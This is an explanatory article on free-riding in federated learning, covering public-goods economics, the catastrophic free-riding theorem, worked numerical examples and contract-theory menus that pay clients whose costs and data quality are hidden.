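# Free-riding in federated learning and the contracts designed to prevent it

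## Federated learning and the economics of shared goods

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model across many parties, each of which keeps its own data. These parties, called clients, may be phones, hospitals, banks or companies. Each client trains the model on its own records and sends only the resulting changes to a coordinating party, the server, which combines them. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They were working at Google and wanted to learn from what people type and photograph on their phones without copying it all to a data centre. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) lists phone keyboards at Google and Apple, drug discovery, medical imaging and insurance risk among the method's uses.

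Every client in such a scheme gives something up, and the finished model may benefit everyone or only someone else. That makes federated learning an economic problem as well as a technical one, and the economics depends on the details of training.

### One round of federated averaging

The standard algorithm, federated averaging, works in rounds. The server picks a random set of clients and sends each of them the current model, which is a long list of numbers called weights. Each client adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors on its own data, working through the records a small batch at a time. A client with 600 records that makes 20 passes over them in batches of 50 makes 240 adjustments. It then sends its new weights back, and the server takes an average in which clients with more records count for more:

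w = Σₖ (nₖ / n) wₖ

Here wₖ stands for the weights from client k, nₖ for its number of records, and n for the total across the clients in the round. Suppose three hospitals with 100, 300 and 600 records return the values 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4 for the same weight. The new value is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.41. The server has to rely on the number of records each hospital reports, because the records never leave the hospital.

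McMahan and colleagues tested model averaging by training two digit-recognition models from the same starting weights on separate samples of 600 images. The plain average of the two models had a much lower error on the full training set than the better of the two. When the models started from different random weights, the average performed badly, which is why the server begins every round by sending every client the same model. An awkward economic side effect is that each client benefits from everybody's earlier work before it has done any of its own in that round.

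### What the clients spend

A client spends data, computation, communication and some privacy. The mix differs a great deal between a phone and a hospital.

McMahan and colleagues treated the computation needed for training on phones as negligible, since each phone holds little data and has a fast processor. The bottleneck was communication, with uploads at 1 MB per second or less. Phones also train only when idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi, so the owner should notice nothing. The owner's remaining concern is privacy, because an update usually contains far less information than the raw data but can still reveal some of it. With one simple kind of language model, the non-zero entries in an update reveal exactly which words the user has typed.

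Organisations face real bills. Tang and Wong, in *An Incentive Mechanism for Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, write an organisation's cost as

C = (C_up + C_down) r + C_lease f + C_cycle f² S D K r

where r is the number of rounds and f the processing speed that the organisation devotes to training. The opening term covers uploading and downloading, and the middle term the lease of servers. The last is the running cost of computation: S records, times D processor cycles per record, times K local updates, in every round. The speed enters squared because faster processors use disproportionately more energy per cycle. In this model the server waits for every organisation before it averages, so a member that leases fewer servers saves money and slows everyone else down. Tang and Wong take the datasets as given, which leaves out the cost of collecting and labelling records, and they put no price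 on privacy. For a hospital those may well be the larger items.

Google has recently moved most of the work off the phone. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which phones upload encrypted training data once and sealed server hardware does the training. That hardware can decrypt the data only for programs that Google has published in advance. This stretches the original idea of federated learning, in which raw data stay on the device, but it fits the looser definition, based on privacy principles, that *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024) proposed.

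Under the older system, training a Japanese keyboard model took 38 days and used 8.5 million of 35.5 million available phones. Of the other 27 million, 20.5 million never received a task from the server and 6.5 million received one but never finished it. The low participation therefore came from scheduling and interruptions, with no sign of free-riding, in which owners contribute little or nothing while benefiting from what others produce. The new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used them all. Its phones do no training, so they cannot skimp on it, but owners can still opt out and the data can still be poor.

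### Who owns the finished model

Avent and colleagues introduced the terms for the two main settings of federated learning. In the cross-device setting, the clients are phones or other small devices, sometimes billions of them. In the cross-silo setting, they are organisations, typically between 2 and 100. A phone will probably take part only once in training a given model, and the server does not track it by name. An organisation takes part repeatedly under its own name, so its partners can later reward or punish it for its earlier behaviour.

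Ownership matters even more, because it affects who would pay for contributions. In the cross-device case, as Tang and Wong describe it, the company that runs the server starts the training and owns the resulting model. If phone owners want something in return for their input, the company is the natural party to pay them. In the cross-silo case, a third party runs the server on behalf of the organisations, which own the model and are therefore both its producers and its consumers. The third party has no use for the model and so no reason to pay for contributions, which means any money has to come from the organisations.

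*Strategic Incentivization for Locally Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2025) says that device clients may not benefit from the finished model, whereas organisations almost always have a stake in its accuracy. Phone owners do get a better keyboard from Google's training. But a company can install the new model on phones that contributed nothing, and one phone among millions makes no visible difference to the model's quality. The prospect of a better keyboard therefore gives an individual owner almost no reason to take part.

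### Public, club and private goods

Economists sort goods by two properties. A good is rival if one person's use leaves less of it for others. It is excludable if somebody can stop people from using it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives the example of a street light. If Bob pays for a light outside his house, his neighbour Sally can walk home by it without dimming it for Bob, and he has no way of stopping her. The light is neither rival nor excludable, which makes it a public good. A loaf of bread is both, so it is a private good. A film in a half-empty cinema is a club good, because it is non-rival but the cinema can turn people away.

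A trained model is non-rival, since it is a file and another copy takes nothing from the existing users. (The commercial advantage it brings is another matter. Avent and colleagues point out that the members of a federation may be competitors, and a bank gains less from a good fraud detector if every other bank has it too.)

Researchers disagree about whether a model is excludable. Tang and Wong say that the resources organisations put into cross-silo training are non-excludable, because an organisation that does no training can still use the model. Avent and colleagues observe that in many practical cases only the participants receive the final model, which would make it a club good. They also mention the option of giving participants models of different quality.

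I think this is a disagreement about rules more than about models.

Excludability depends on technology and law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of radio, which anyone could pick up until digital broadcasting made it easy to exclude people. CORE Econ's textbook chapter *Unit 10 Market successes and failures* treats excludability as a matter of degree. A federation can keep outsiders from using its model with encryption or a contract, and the organisations studied in *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice* (Kuo, Yadav and Smith, 2025) do sign contracts on who may use the model. The model is therefore a club good with respect to outsiders. It behaves like a public good among members under plain federated averaging, because every member gets the same model however little it contributed, though the members could change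 that rule.

In the cross-device case, the company owns the model and buys inputs for it. Processor time on a phone is a private good, so auctions, prices and purchase contracts suit that setting better.

### Hidden types, hidden effort and the terms of a contract

Contract theory studies how one party, the principal, should design incentives for another, the agent, who knows something the principal does not. Carroll (2021), in *Contract Theory*, notes that if everyone were perfectly informed, there would essentially be no incentive problem. In federated learning, the server is the principal and the clients are the agents. In a cross-silo federation, the server acts for the members jointly, so its goal is usually their total welfare rather than its own profit.

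The server lacks two kinds of information. The first is a client's hidden type, a fixed trait that the server cannot see before contracting. For example, a hospital may know that a third of its scans are mislabeled when the server does not. Economists call this problem adverse selection. The second is hidden effort, a choice that the server cannot see after contracting, as when the hospital makes only two of the twenty passes over its data that it agreed to make. Economists call this moral hazard. Carroll warns that the term "adverse selection" comes from insurance, where the most generous policies attract the sickest customers, and that people also use it for models in which nothing adverse happens. A server that receives a poor update may be unable to tell whether bad labels or skipped passes caused it, although the two problems call for different contracts.

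Some notation makes the conditions on a contract precise. Let a contract require a contribution x in return for a reward r, which includes any use of the model. The contribution costs a client of type θ the amount c(x, θ), and staying out is worth u₀ to it. The **participation constraint** states that the client does at least as well by joining:

r − c(x, θ) ≥ u₀

*Incentive Mechanisms for Federated Learning* (Tu, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) sets u₀, the payoff from not participating, at zero. This is reasonable for a phone, but a hospital can train a model on its own records, so its u₀ is the value of that model. The hospitals with the most data may therefore be the hardest to attract.

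The **incentive constraint** states that the client does best by taking the contract designed for its type. For every other contract (x′, r′) on offer,

r − c(x, θ) ≥ r′ − c(x′, θ)

Suppose one hospital spends €1 on preparing each record, another spends €2, and neither gains anything by staying out. The server offers €200 for 100 records or €450 for 300. The cheaper hospital earns €150 on the large contract and €100 on the small one, so it takes the large one. The more expensive hospital would lose €150 on the large contract and break even on the small one. If the server cuts the large payment to €390, the cheaper hospital would earn only €90 on it, so it switches to the small contract. When effort is hidden, the condition has the same form, but x′ is any other effort the client could choose, and the rewards are expected values because the server bases payment on a noisy result.

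Clients also respond to one another. An **equilibrium** is a set of choices from which no client gains by changing its own choice alone. If uᵢ is client i's payoff, xᵢ its choice and x₋ᵢ the choices of all the others, then for every client i and every alternative yᵢ,

uᵢ(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(yᵢ, x₋ᵢ)

An equilibrium can leave everyone worse off than cooperation would. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two people each value a public good at 100, and it costs 150. If they split the cost equally, each gains 25. If only one pays, that person loses 50 and the other gains 100. Each does better by not paying, whatever the other does, so neither pays and both gain nothing. Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan (2022) prove in *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning* that naively sharing a model can lead to similar free-riding and eliminate the benefits of collaboration.

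The **first-best** is the outcome the server could reach if it saw every type and every effort. It could then name each client's contribution and pay just enough to make joining worthwhile, so it would choose the contributions that maximise total value minus total cost:

maximise V(x₁, …, x_N) − Σᵢ c(xᵢ, θᵢ)

where V is the value of the model to everyone who uses it. In the two-person example the first-best is to produce the good, which is worth 200 and costs 150. Hidden effort does not always put the first-best out of reach. Carroll shows that if the agent does not mind risk and can bear losses, the principal can in effect sell it the whole output for a fixed price, and the agent then has every reason to work efficiently. Few phone owners would sign a contract under which they might end up owing Google money.

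### Five answers

Researchers have proposed five main ways to get clients to contribute. These methods differ in what the server must observe and what it can pay or withhold.

| Answer | What the server must be able to see | What it pays or withholds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A menu of contracts | The range of client types, though not who is which, and whether each client delivers the task it picked | Money |
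| Payment for results | A noisy measure of what the client's work achieved, such as accuracy on test data | Money that rises or falls with the measure |
| Payment with the model | How much each client contributed | Accuracy: clients that contribute less get a worse model, and no money changes hands |
| Transfers and long-term cooperation among members | Members' reports to the server, or their past conduct | Members pay one another or threaten to stop cooperating; the server needs no funds of its own |
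| Checks on contributions | The updates themselves, or enough about them to spot a fake | A place in the average, or in the federation |

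## Why clients contribute too little to a shared model

A client that adds records to a shared model pays the whole cost of collecting them but shares the benefit with every other member, so it collects too few. Economists worked out this logic for public goods long before federated learning existed. They derived a condition for how much of a shared good a group should have and predicted how much its members would provide voluntarily.

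### The efficient amount of a shared good

The condition comes from Paul Samuelson's 1954 article "The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure". A baker should bake another loaf if one buyer values it at more than it costs, but everybody enjoys the same unit of a public good, so their valuations are added together. In the UC Santa Barbara lecture notes *Public Goods and Private Goods*, Cecil and Dorothy share a flat and must choose its size. The size is efficient when the amounts they would each give up for a little more space add up to the cost of that space. If another square metre costs €10 a month and is worth €6 to Cecil and €5 to Dorothy, they should rent it, although neither would pay for it alone.

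Now let N clients share a model trained on M records. Write a(M) for the value of its accuracy to each client, a′(M) for the gain from one more record, and c for the cost of a record. Samuelson's condition becomes

N × a′(M) = c

A client acting in its own interest stops contributing records when a′(M) = c. At that point, one more record would benefit the group by N times the record's cost.

The server cannot fix this simply by charging members according to what they say the model is worth to them, because a member that understates its interest pays less and gets the same model. The blog post *Paul Samuelson* (2017) quotes Samuelson's remark that "it is in the selfish interest of each person to give false signals".

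### What people provide voluntarily

Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986), in *On the private provision of public goods*, studied people who divide their wealth between private spending and a public good. They proved that under weak assumptions exactly one equilibrium exists, and that a small redistribution of wealth among the contributors does not change the total they give to the public good.

Suppose two hospitals have €500,000 and €400,000 to divide between their own equipment and a shared dataset. Each hospital's utility is ln x + ln G, where x is its spending on equipment and G is total spending on the dataset. Each hospital contributes until x equals G. The hospitals therefore contribute €200,000 and €100,000, which makes G €300,000 and leaves each with €300,000 for equipment. Samuelson's condition for efficiency requires G to equal the two hospitals' combined equipment spending, which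 gives €450,000, so voluntary contributions fund only two-thirds of the efficient amount.

If the richer hospital gives the poorer one €50,000, each contributes €150,000 and the total is again €300,000. The total stays the same because a contributor's choice depends on the sum of its own wealth and what the others contribute, as Faias, Moreno-García and Myles (2020) explain in *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian*. The richer hospital has €50,000 less, but its partner contributes €50,000 more, so it faces the same options as before.

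This works only while the same members go on contributing. If the poorer hospital hands €150,000 to the richer one, it stops contributing and the richer one pays €325,000, so the total rises. Equalising incomes can therefore reduce the supply of a public good, which *Twenty surprising years of BBV* (Andreoni and Kanbur, 2007) lists among the surprising results of the BBV paper. Another is that a lump-sum tax on givers, if spent on the good, reduces their gifts by the same amount. If a federation charged each hospital a €50,000 fee to buy data, each would cut its voluntary contribution by €50,000.

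Andreoni showed in 1988 that in a large group only the richest person contributes, as Faias and colleagues recount. Similarly, in federated learning, the client with the lowest costs can end up as the only contributor.

### The free-riding theorem

Karimireddy and colleagues give client i a cost of cᵢ for every record it collects. If it trains alone on m records, its utility is

uᵢ(m) = a(m) − cᵢm

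Accuracy rises with m, but more slowly as m grows. The client collects until the next record adds less accuracy than it costs, which is where a′(m) = cᵢ, provided that collecting leaves it better off than doing nothing. Let m* be the amount the client with the lowest cost, c₁, would collect alone.

Under plain sharing, the server trains on all the records and gives every client the resulting model. Client i's utility is now a(M) − cᵢmᵢ, where M is the total number of records. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that in equilibrium M is still m*, and the client with the lowest cost per record supplies all of it. They call this catastrophic free-riding.

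The proof compares marginal gain with marginal cost. If the total M were below m*, the client with the lowest cost per record would gain by raising it to m*, for the same reason that it would collect m* records if it were alone. If M were above m*, one more record would add less than c₁, the lowest cost of any client, so every contributor would gain by cutting back. M must therefore equal m*. At this total the last record is worth exactly c₁, which is too little to justify a record from any client with a higher cost.

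If several clients tie for the lowest cost, the total is still m*, but the theorem does not determine which of them supply it. One may supply all of it, or they may split it.

Karimireddy and colleagues apply the result to a law that forces makers of driverless cars to share their driving data. Each company would collect less, expecting to use its rivals' data, and would end up training on almost the same amount as before.

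The theorem does not depend on one particular description of learning. *FACT or Fiction* (Bornstein, Mohamed and colleagues, 2024) starts from a bound on how fast training converges, in which the remaining error is proportional to 1/M, where M is the total number of records contributed. It finds that a client's best contribution is the amount it would use alone minus whatever the others supply. A client that would use 5,000 records alone adds 2,000 if the others bring 3,000, and nothing if they bring 5,000.

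### Ten clients in numbers

For worked examples, Karimireddy and colleagues use the formula

a(m) = A − 2√(k/m)

and set accuracy to zero wherever this would be negative. A is the best accuracy that unlimited data could give and k measures the difficulty of the task. The formula simplifies a standard guarantee from learning theory, so it describes an accuracy that a client can count on more than one that anybody has measured.

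Let A = 0.95, k = 10 and c = 0.00001 for each of ten clients. At this cost, collecting 1,000 records is as bad for a client as losing one percentage point of accuracy. The slope of the formula is √k / m^(3/2), and setting it equal to c gives

m* = (k/c²)^(1/3) ≈ 4,642

Working alone, each client collects 4,642 records and reaches an accuracy of 0.857. Subtracting the collection cost of 0.046 leaves a utility of 0.811. Under plain sharing, the ten clients collect 4,642 records in total, the same number that each would collect alone.

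The total that maximises welfare satisfies 10 × a′(M) = c. It is 10^(2/3) times m*, or about 21,544 records.

| | Each client alone | Plain sharing | Welfare-maximising total, equal shares |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Records behind each model | 4,642 | 4,642 | 21,544 |
| Records collected by all ten | 46,416 | 4,642 | 21,544 |
| Accuracy | 0.857 | 0.857 | 0.907 |
| Utility per client | 0.811 | 0.811 if one client collects everything, 0.857 for the other nine | 0.885 |
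| Total utility | 8.11 | 8.53 | 8.85 |

If a client adds 1,000 records to the pool of 4,642, accuracy rises by 0.0086, but the records cost that client 0.01. Nobody closes the gap because the client adding the records would lose by it, even though the ten clients together would gain 0.086.

By the utility measure that Karimireddy and colleagues use, plain sharing raises total utility from 8.11 to 8.53, which is 56% of the possible improvement. Their statement that free-riding completely erodes the benefits of sharing is therefore too strong by that measure. However, the entire gain comes from nine clients no longer paying to collect data, and no client gets a better model.

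The shortfall grows with the number of clients. With 100 such clients, the efficient total is 100,000 records, but plain sharing still produces only 4,642. The shortfall also depends on how quickly returns diminish. If the error is proportional to 1/m^α, the efficient total is N^(1/(1+α)) times what one client would collect alone. The example above has α = ½, so ten clients should together collect 4.6 times as much as one. The error in Bornstein and colleagues' bound has α = 1, so the multiple is only 3.2. Free-riding therefore causes the largest shortfall on tasks where accuracy improves slowly but keeps improving as data is added.

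Giving the clients some data does not increase the total. If the server contributes 2,000 public records, the clients collect only 2,642 more, and the total stays at 4,642. A quota of 300 records per client brings in 3,000, and the clients add another 1,642, so the total is again unchanged. Only a quota above 464 records per client would raise it, and the server would have to be able to enforce that quota.

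When costs are linear and one client has a lower cost per record than the rest, the least expensive way to collect 21,544 records is to have that client collect them all. The inefficiency is that the client stops at 4,642 because nobody pays it to collect more.

### Tasks too expensive for any one client

Hospitals and companies often federate because they cannot manage a task alone. Plain sharing can fail completely in this case.

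A small dataset may be worth nothing. Karimireddy and colleagues give the example of a driverless-car model that has to pass a safety rule before anyone can sell it. In the formula above, accuracy is positive only when 2√(k/m) is less than A, so a client needs more than 4k/A² records, which means at least 45 when A = 0.95 and k = 10.

There is also a maximum cost. Substituting m* into the utility function gives

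u(m*) = A − 3(kc)^(1/3)

This is positive only if c is below A³/27k, which is 0.0032 in the example. (Karimireddy and colleagues print the two thresholds as 4A²/k and A³/3k, but these do not follow from their utility function. At a cost of A³/3k, the client's utility would be about −1.08A.)

Now suppose each record costs 0.01, perhaps because a specialist must label it. No client would attempt the task alone. If ten clients collected 22 records each, they would reach an accuracy of 0.524 and each have a utility of 0.304, so the project is well worth doing. Splitting the work ten ways has the same effect as cutting the cost per record to a tenth, and the task remains worthwhile for the group up to a cost of 0.032 per record.

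Under plain sharing, no client starts contributing, because if the others contribute nothing, it would lose by contributing, just as it would alone. The clients also cannot settle on a positive total contribution when one of them has a strictly lower cost of contributing than the rest. By the argument in the proof, only that client would still be willing to contribute at the margin, so it would have to supply the whole total itself, and it would rather contribute nothing.

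Karimireddy and colleagues conclude that zero contribution is the only possible equilibrium, but clients with exactly equal costs can have a second one. At a cost of 0.005 per record, ten identical clients have an equilibrium in which each contributes about 7 records and gets a utility of 0.176. Their total is 74 records, far below the efficient total of 342. A client that dropped out would save 0.037 in costs but lose 0.040 in accuracy. With ten clients, this equilibrium exists up to a cost of about A³/9.3k, or 0.0093, and disappears if one client's cost per record is even slightly lower than the others'.

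In *Social Welfare Maximization in Cross-Silo Federated Learning*, Chen, Hu and Jiang find the same failure when organisations choose how many rounds of training to join instead of how many records to collect. If an organisation's own training would cost it more than the resulting model is worth to it, its best choice is to join no rounds, whatever the others do. When this is true of every organisation, they all send empty updates. They do so even though Chen, Hu and Jiang assume that full participation would be worth more in total than it costs, which is reasonable because a federation would probably not be set up otherwise.

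### Clients with different data

All these results depend on the assumption that a record from one client is as useful to the others as one of their own. Karimireddy and colleagues defend this assumption for cases such as labelling random images from a public collection, but call it a significant limitation elsewhere. A children's hospital, for example, cannot rely on scans from a geriatric clinic.

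Suppose each of the ten clients in the example finds another client's record half as useful as one of its own. Each then contributes 844 records, and the total rises from 4,642 to about 8,440. No client free-rides completely, because other clients' data can't fully replace its own. But each still stops once it has the equivalent of 4,642 records of its own, so its accuracy on its own cases is 0.857, the same as if it had trained alone. The efficient contribution would be about 2,630 records each.

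Differences between clients can also worsen the problem. In *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025), every client wants to reach a target accuracy on its own kind of data, so who supplies the records matters as well as how many there are. There may then be no equilibrium in which clients make definite choices rather than randomizing. Where there is one, even the best can be arbitrarily more costly to the clients than cooperation.

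*Evaluating and Incentivizing Diverse Data Contributions in Collaborative Learning* (2023) finds that plain sharing is efficient in its setting, but criticises it as unfair because some clients still contribute far less than others, either because their data differ or because their costs are higher. This is a weaker criticism than that of Karimireddy and colleagues, in whose model clients collect too little data in total.

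Clients also differ in how much data they have. *Understanding Federated Learning Through the Lens of Mechanism Design* (2026) gives each client its own payoff function and a limit on the number of records it can contribute. This limit matters a great deal to the theorem. If each of the ten clients has only 1,000 records, it can reach an accuracy of 0.75 alone. Together they still contribute 4,642 records, so at least five of them have to take part, and everyone's accuracy rises to 0.857. Plain sharing works much better when data are scarce, as they are for hospitals studying a rare disease, than when they are merely expensive.

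### Costs, private benefits and timing

A constant cost per record is plausible for sensors that draw steady power, the example Bornstein and colleagues use. It is less plausible for lost privacy, since each further disclosure may do more harm than the last, or for a labelling team that has to work overtime. *Incentivizing Data Contribution in Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (2022) models a marginal privacy cost that rises with the amount contributed, and proves that an equilibrium still exists.

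When each record costs a client more than the last, the work of collecting data spreads across the clients. Suppose the cost of the next record is proportional to the number a client has already collected, and a client alone would again stop at 4,642 records. Under plain sharing, ten such clients contribute about 1,166 each, for a total of 11,659. The shared model now has an accuracy of 0.891, which is better than any client could achieve alone. The efficient total also rises, to about 29,290, so the clients collect 40% of what they should, compared with 22% when costs are linear.

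The theorem also leaves out any private benefit from contributing. Bernheim's *On the Voluntary and Involuntary Provision of Public Goods* (1986) showed that assuming people care about their own gifts only through the total leads to untenable conclusions, and called for a fresh look at why people give. An organisation might gain a reputation, or get cleaner records for its other projects. If such benefits covered half the cost of each record in the ten-client example, the total would rise to 7,368. If they covered the full cost, as they would for a hospital that has to label its scans for patient care anyway, the client would have no reason to hold anything back. Only the extra cost of contributing matters, and it may be small for data that already exist.

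The theorem assumes that everyone chooses at once, but one organisation may be able to commit before the others and leave them to collect the data. Suppose one hospital has a cost of 0.00001 per record and another a cost of 0.00002. If they choose together, the lower-cost hospital collects 4,642 records and the other collects none. If the lower-cost hospital moves first and can credibly refuse to collect anything, the other collects 2,924 records, as it would have alone. The total falls by 37%, but the lower-cost hospital's utility rises from 0.811 to 0.833, the accuracy of the shared model, because it no longer has any collection costs.

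When a task is not worthwhile for any client alone, contributing in turn can help. Suppose two hospitals each face a cost of 0.005 per record. If the first collects 32 records, the second finds it just worthwhile to add the 42 needed to complete the task. The first also gains, since its records cost 0.16 and it gets an accuracy of 0.215. This works only if the first contribution is large enough to make the second worthwhile and the first hospital trusts the second to follow.

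### Joining or staying out

Some clients can only join the training or skip it, not adjust how much they contribute. *Free-Rider Games for Federated Learning with Selfish Clients in NextG Wireless Networks* (Sagduyu, 2022) studies this choice for sensors that learn to classify radio signals. The server broadcasts the model over the air, so a sensor can skip training to save its battery and still receive the model.

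In a two-client example, the model's accuracy is 0.5 if neither client trains, 0.8 if one does and 0.9 if both do. Training costs each client c. It adds 0.1 to accuracy if the other client also trains and 0.3 if the other does not. Both clients therefore train when c is below 0.1, and neither does when c is above 0.3. This is milder than catastrophic free-riding because both clients train when the cost is low.

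When the cost of training, c, is between 0.1 and 0.3, each client is better off training only if the other does not. In one kind of equilibrium, one client trains and the other free-rides. In another, both choose at random whether to train, and each free-rides with probability 5(c − 0.1). At a cost of 0.2 that probability is one half, so a quarter of the time neither client trains, even though either would have been better off training. Sagduyu finds that the probability of free-riding rises with both the cost and the number of clients.

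The loss is greatest at a cost of 0.3, where he calculates it as about 18% of total utility. He compares the outcome in which neither client trains with the best outcome in which both join with the same probability. If the clients could agree that one of them trains, their total utility would be 1.3 instead of 1.0, which makes the loss 23%. One client's training raises accuracy by 0.3 for each of the two, so it is worth doing up to a cost of 0.6, but neither client will train if the cost is above 0.3.

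Requiring clients to contribute a full share or nothing does not solve the problem in larger groups. Suppose that the server in the ten-client example with linear costs tells every client to contribute its efficient share of 2,154 records or stay out. The second client to join raises accuracy by 0.040 at a cost of 0.022, so it joins. The third would add only 0.018, which is less than its cost, so it and the other seven stay out. The federation ends up with 4,309 records, slightly fewer than if the server had let clients contribute any amount. In this example, the server gives the model to every client, including those that stay out. Clients would lose much more by staying out if the server could withhold the model from them or give them a less accurate one.

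## Paying clients whose costs and data quality are hidden

A company that trains a model on other people's phones can pay the owners to take part, whether or not they want the model. But it is hard to know how much to pay. Training costs the owner of an old phone with a weak battery more than the owner of a new one, and every owner would gain by claiming to have the old phone. Wang, Wu and colleagues note in *Paid with Models* that a coordinator cannot verify the costs clients report without expensive audits.

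Contract theory lets a server pay clients without asking them their costs. The server publishes a menu of tasks, each with its own payment, and every client picks one. If the payments are set correctly, clients with lower costs choose larger tasks, so each client's choice reveals its cost. Economists call this screening. *A Comprehensive Survey of Incentive Mechanism for Federated Learning* (Zeng et al., 2021) traces these menus to public procurement, where a buyer writes the contracts before it knows the suppliers' costs. *Incentive-Based Federated Learning* (2025) describes contract theory as the most common approach when a central server runs the federation.

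The approach works even on clients that have no use for the model, and the server needs to know only how common each level of cost is. (Wang and colleagues write menus that pay in models of different accuracy, but most of this literature pays in money.)

### A menu for two types

Suppose a unit of data costs a client either 1 or 2, with equal probability, and s units from one client are worth 20√s to the server.

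If the server can see the client's cost, it asks for more data until the value of the next unit, 10/√s, equals the cost of that unit. It therefore asks a low-cost client for 100 units and a high-cost client for 25, and pays them 100 and 50, which just covers their costs. Its profit is 100 from the low-cost client and 50 from the high-cost client, or 75 on average.

The same two contracts fail if the server offers both and lets each client choose. A low-cost client makes no profit on the large contract but makes 25 on the small one, which pays 50 for work that costs it 25. Every client therefore takes the small contract, and the server's profit falls to 50.

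The server could raise the payment for the large contract to 125. A low-cost client then earns 25 on either contract, and the theory assumes a client with equally good options takes the one meant for it. That 25 is an information rent, the extra gain a client earns because the server cannot see its type. The server's expected profit is then 62.5.

It can do better by shrinking the small task. If that task is s₂ units, the server must pay 2s₂ for it, or high-cost clients will refuse. A low-cost client could do the same task for s₂, so the server must leave it a rent of

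2s₂ − s₂ = s₂

Each unit that the server removes from the small task therefore saves it 1 whenever it meets a low-cost client. The first cuts cost it almost nothing. Going from 25 units to 24 loses the server 0.02 with a high-cost client, because the 25th unit was worth barely more than its cost. The server should stop cutting when the next unit is worth its cost of 2 plus the 1 that it adds to the rent:

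10/√s₂ = 2 + 1

This gives a task of 11.1 units for a payment of 22.2. Low-cost clients now need a rent of only 11.1, so the large contract pays 111.1.

The large task stays at 100 units because its size does not affect anyone's rent. A high-cost client would lose 88.9 by taking it, so the server does not need to shrink it to deter such clients. Doing so would only give up data that are worth more than they cost.

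| What the server offers | Low-cost client | High-cost client | Rent of a low-cost client | Server's expected profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Costs visible | 100 units for 100 | 25 units for 50 | 0 | 75 |
| Costs hidden, same tasks | 100 units for 125 | 25 units for 50 | 25 | 62.5 |
| Costs hidden, best menu | 100 units for 111.1 | 11.1 units for 22.2 | 11.1 | 66.7 |
| Costs hidden, large contract only | 100 units for 100 | Nothing | 0 | 50 |

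Hiding clients' costs from the server reduces its expected profit by 8.3. Of this, 5.6 goes to low-cost clients as rent, and the other 2.8 is a net loss because the server doesn't collect some data that would have been worth collecting.

*Incentive-Based Federated Learning* observes that these contracts mostly promote the server's profit rather than collective welfare. In the example, a server that valued the clients' gains as much as its own would keep the tasks at 100 and 25 units and pay the full rent of 25. This would suit a cross-silo federation if it can raise the money.

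Excluding high-cost clients is sometimes the most profitable policy. If joining also costs every client a fixed amount, the server has to cover it for both types. When this fixed cost is above 33.3 in this example, the server earns more by offering only the large contract.

### Data quality and processor speed

Kang, Xiong and colleagues (2019), in *Incentive Design for Efficient Federated Learning in Mobile Networks*, apply this reasoning to phones with data of different quality. A base station buys training from the phones and wants each round to finish quickly. Each contract specifies a processor speed f and a reward R. The hidden type is the quality of the phone's data, θ, and a phone with better data needs fewer passes over them in each round. Its payoff is

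R − k f²/θ − e

where k collects constants such as the number of records, and e is the energy spent on sending the update. Doubling θ halves the energy that a given speed costs the phone. Phones with good data are therefore the low-cost clients, and they choose the contracts with high speeds.

With ten types, the menu has to satisfy 10 participation constraints and 90 incentive constraints, one for each pairing of a type with another type's contract. Kang and colleagues reduce these to ten. They first show that better types must get faster speeds and higher rewards. The menu then works if the lowest type is willing to join and each of the other nine prefers its own contract to the one just below. Suppose type 3 prefers its contract to type 2's, and type 2 prefers its own to type 1's. Extra speed costs type 3 less than it costs type 2, so type 3 must also prefer type 2's contract to type 1's,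 and therefore prefers its own to both.

The server sets the rewards starting with the lowest type, whose cost it covers. Each higher type gets the reward of the type below it plus its own cost of doing the extra work. In the two-type example, the small contract pays 22.2. The large one requires another 88.9 units at a cost of 1 each, so it pays 22.2 + 88.9 = 111.1.

Kang and colleagues simulated a base station and 100 data owners using MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. The owners fell into ten equally likely types, and the accuracy of their local data ranged from 20% to 92%. The time limit was 600 units and the reward budget was 10,000. The base station's profit fell when the researchers lowered the ceiling on data accuracy from 98% to 78%. Its profit was higher with the menu of contracts than in a Stackelberg game, in which the server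 moves first and the clients then choose their contributions freely. Kang and colleagues plotted the payoffs of types 2, 4, 6 and 8, and each type did best with the contract meant for it.

The simulated owners follow the payoff formula that the researchers used to derive the menu, so that last result confirms the algebra but is not evidence of how real phone owners would choose. The results cover only profits and payoffs, not the better learning accuracy promised in the abstract.

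The model also simplifies the effect of poor data by treating it as extra work for the phone, which must train longer to reach a given accuracy. But if a third of the phone's labels are wrong, more passes will not correct them, and the errors will make the shared model worse.

### Two hidden traits in one ranking

Clients usually differ in more than one way. A phone may be cheap to run but slow to upload, and in synchronous training the other clients have to wait for it. In *Incentive Mechanism Design for Federated Learning with Multi-Dimensional Private Information*, Ding, Fang and Huang study a server that knows neither a client's cost per unit of data, θ, nor its communication time, t. The server sets one deadline for all clients and offers a menu of data amounts and rewards. Total training time T is fixed, so a longer deadline means fewer rounds.

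Ding and colleagues calculate what it would cost the server, in lost accuracy and in payments, to hire only clients of one type:

G(θ, t) = γ₁t/T + 1.89 γ₁^(2/3) γ₂^(1/3) θ^(1/3)

The server gives accuracy a weight of γ₁ and money a weight of γ₂. The formula combines a client's two traits into a single score, and the lowest score is best. With the weights used in the simulation, the two terms have almost identical coefficients, so clients are ranked approximately by t plus the cube root of θ.

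| Type | Cost per unit of data (θ) | Communication time (t) | t plus cube root of θ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 17.6 | 1.5 | 4.1 |
| B | 9.3 | 4.0 | 6.1 |
| C | 357.9 | 1.3 | 8.4 |
| D | 46.7 | 7.5 | 11.1 |
| E | 175.6 | 8.5 | 14.1 |

If the server can see every client's type, it hires only type A. Costs are proportional to the amount of data, all clients draw their data from the same distribution, and nothing limits how much a client can supply, so hiring any other type would only add expense.

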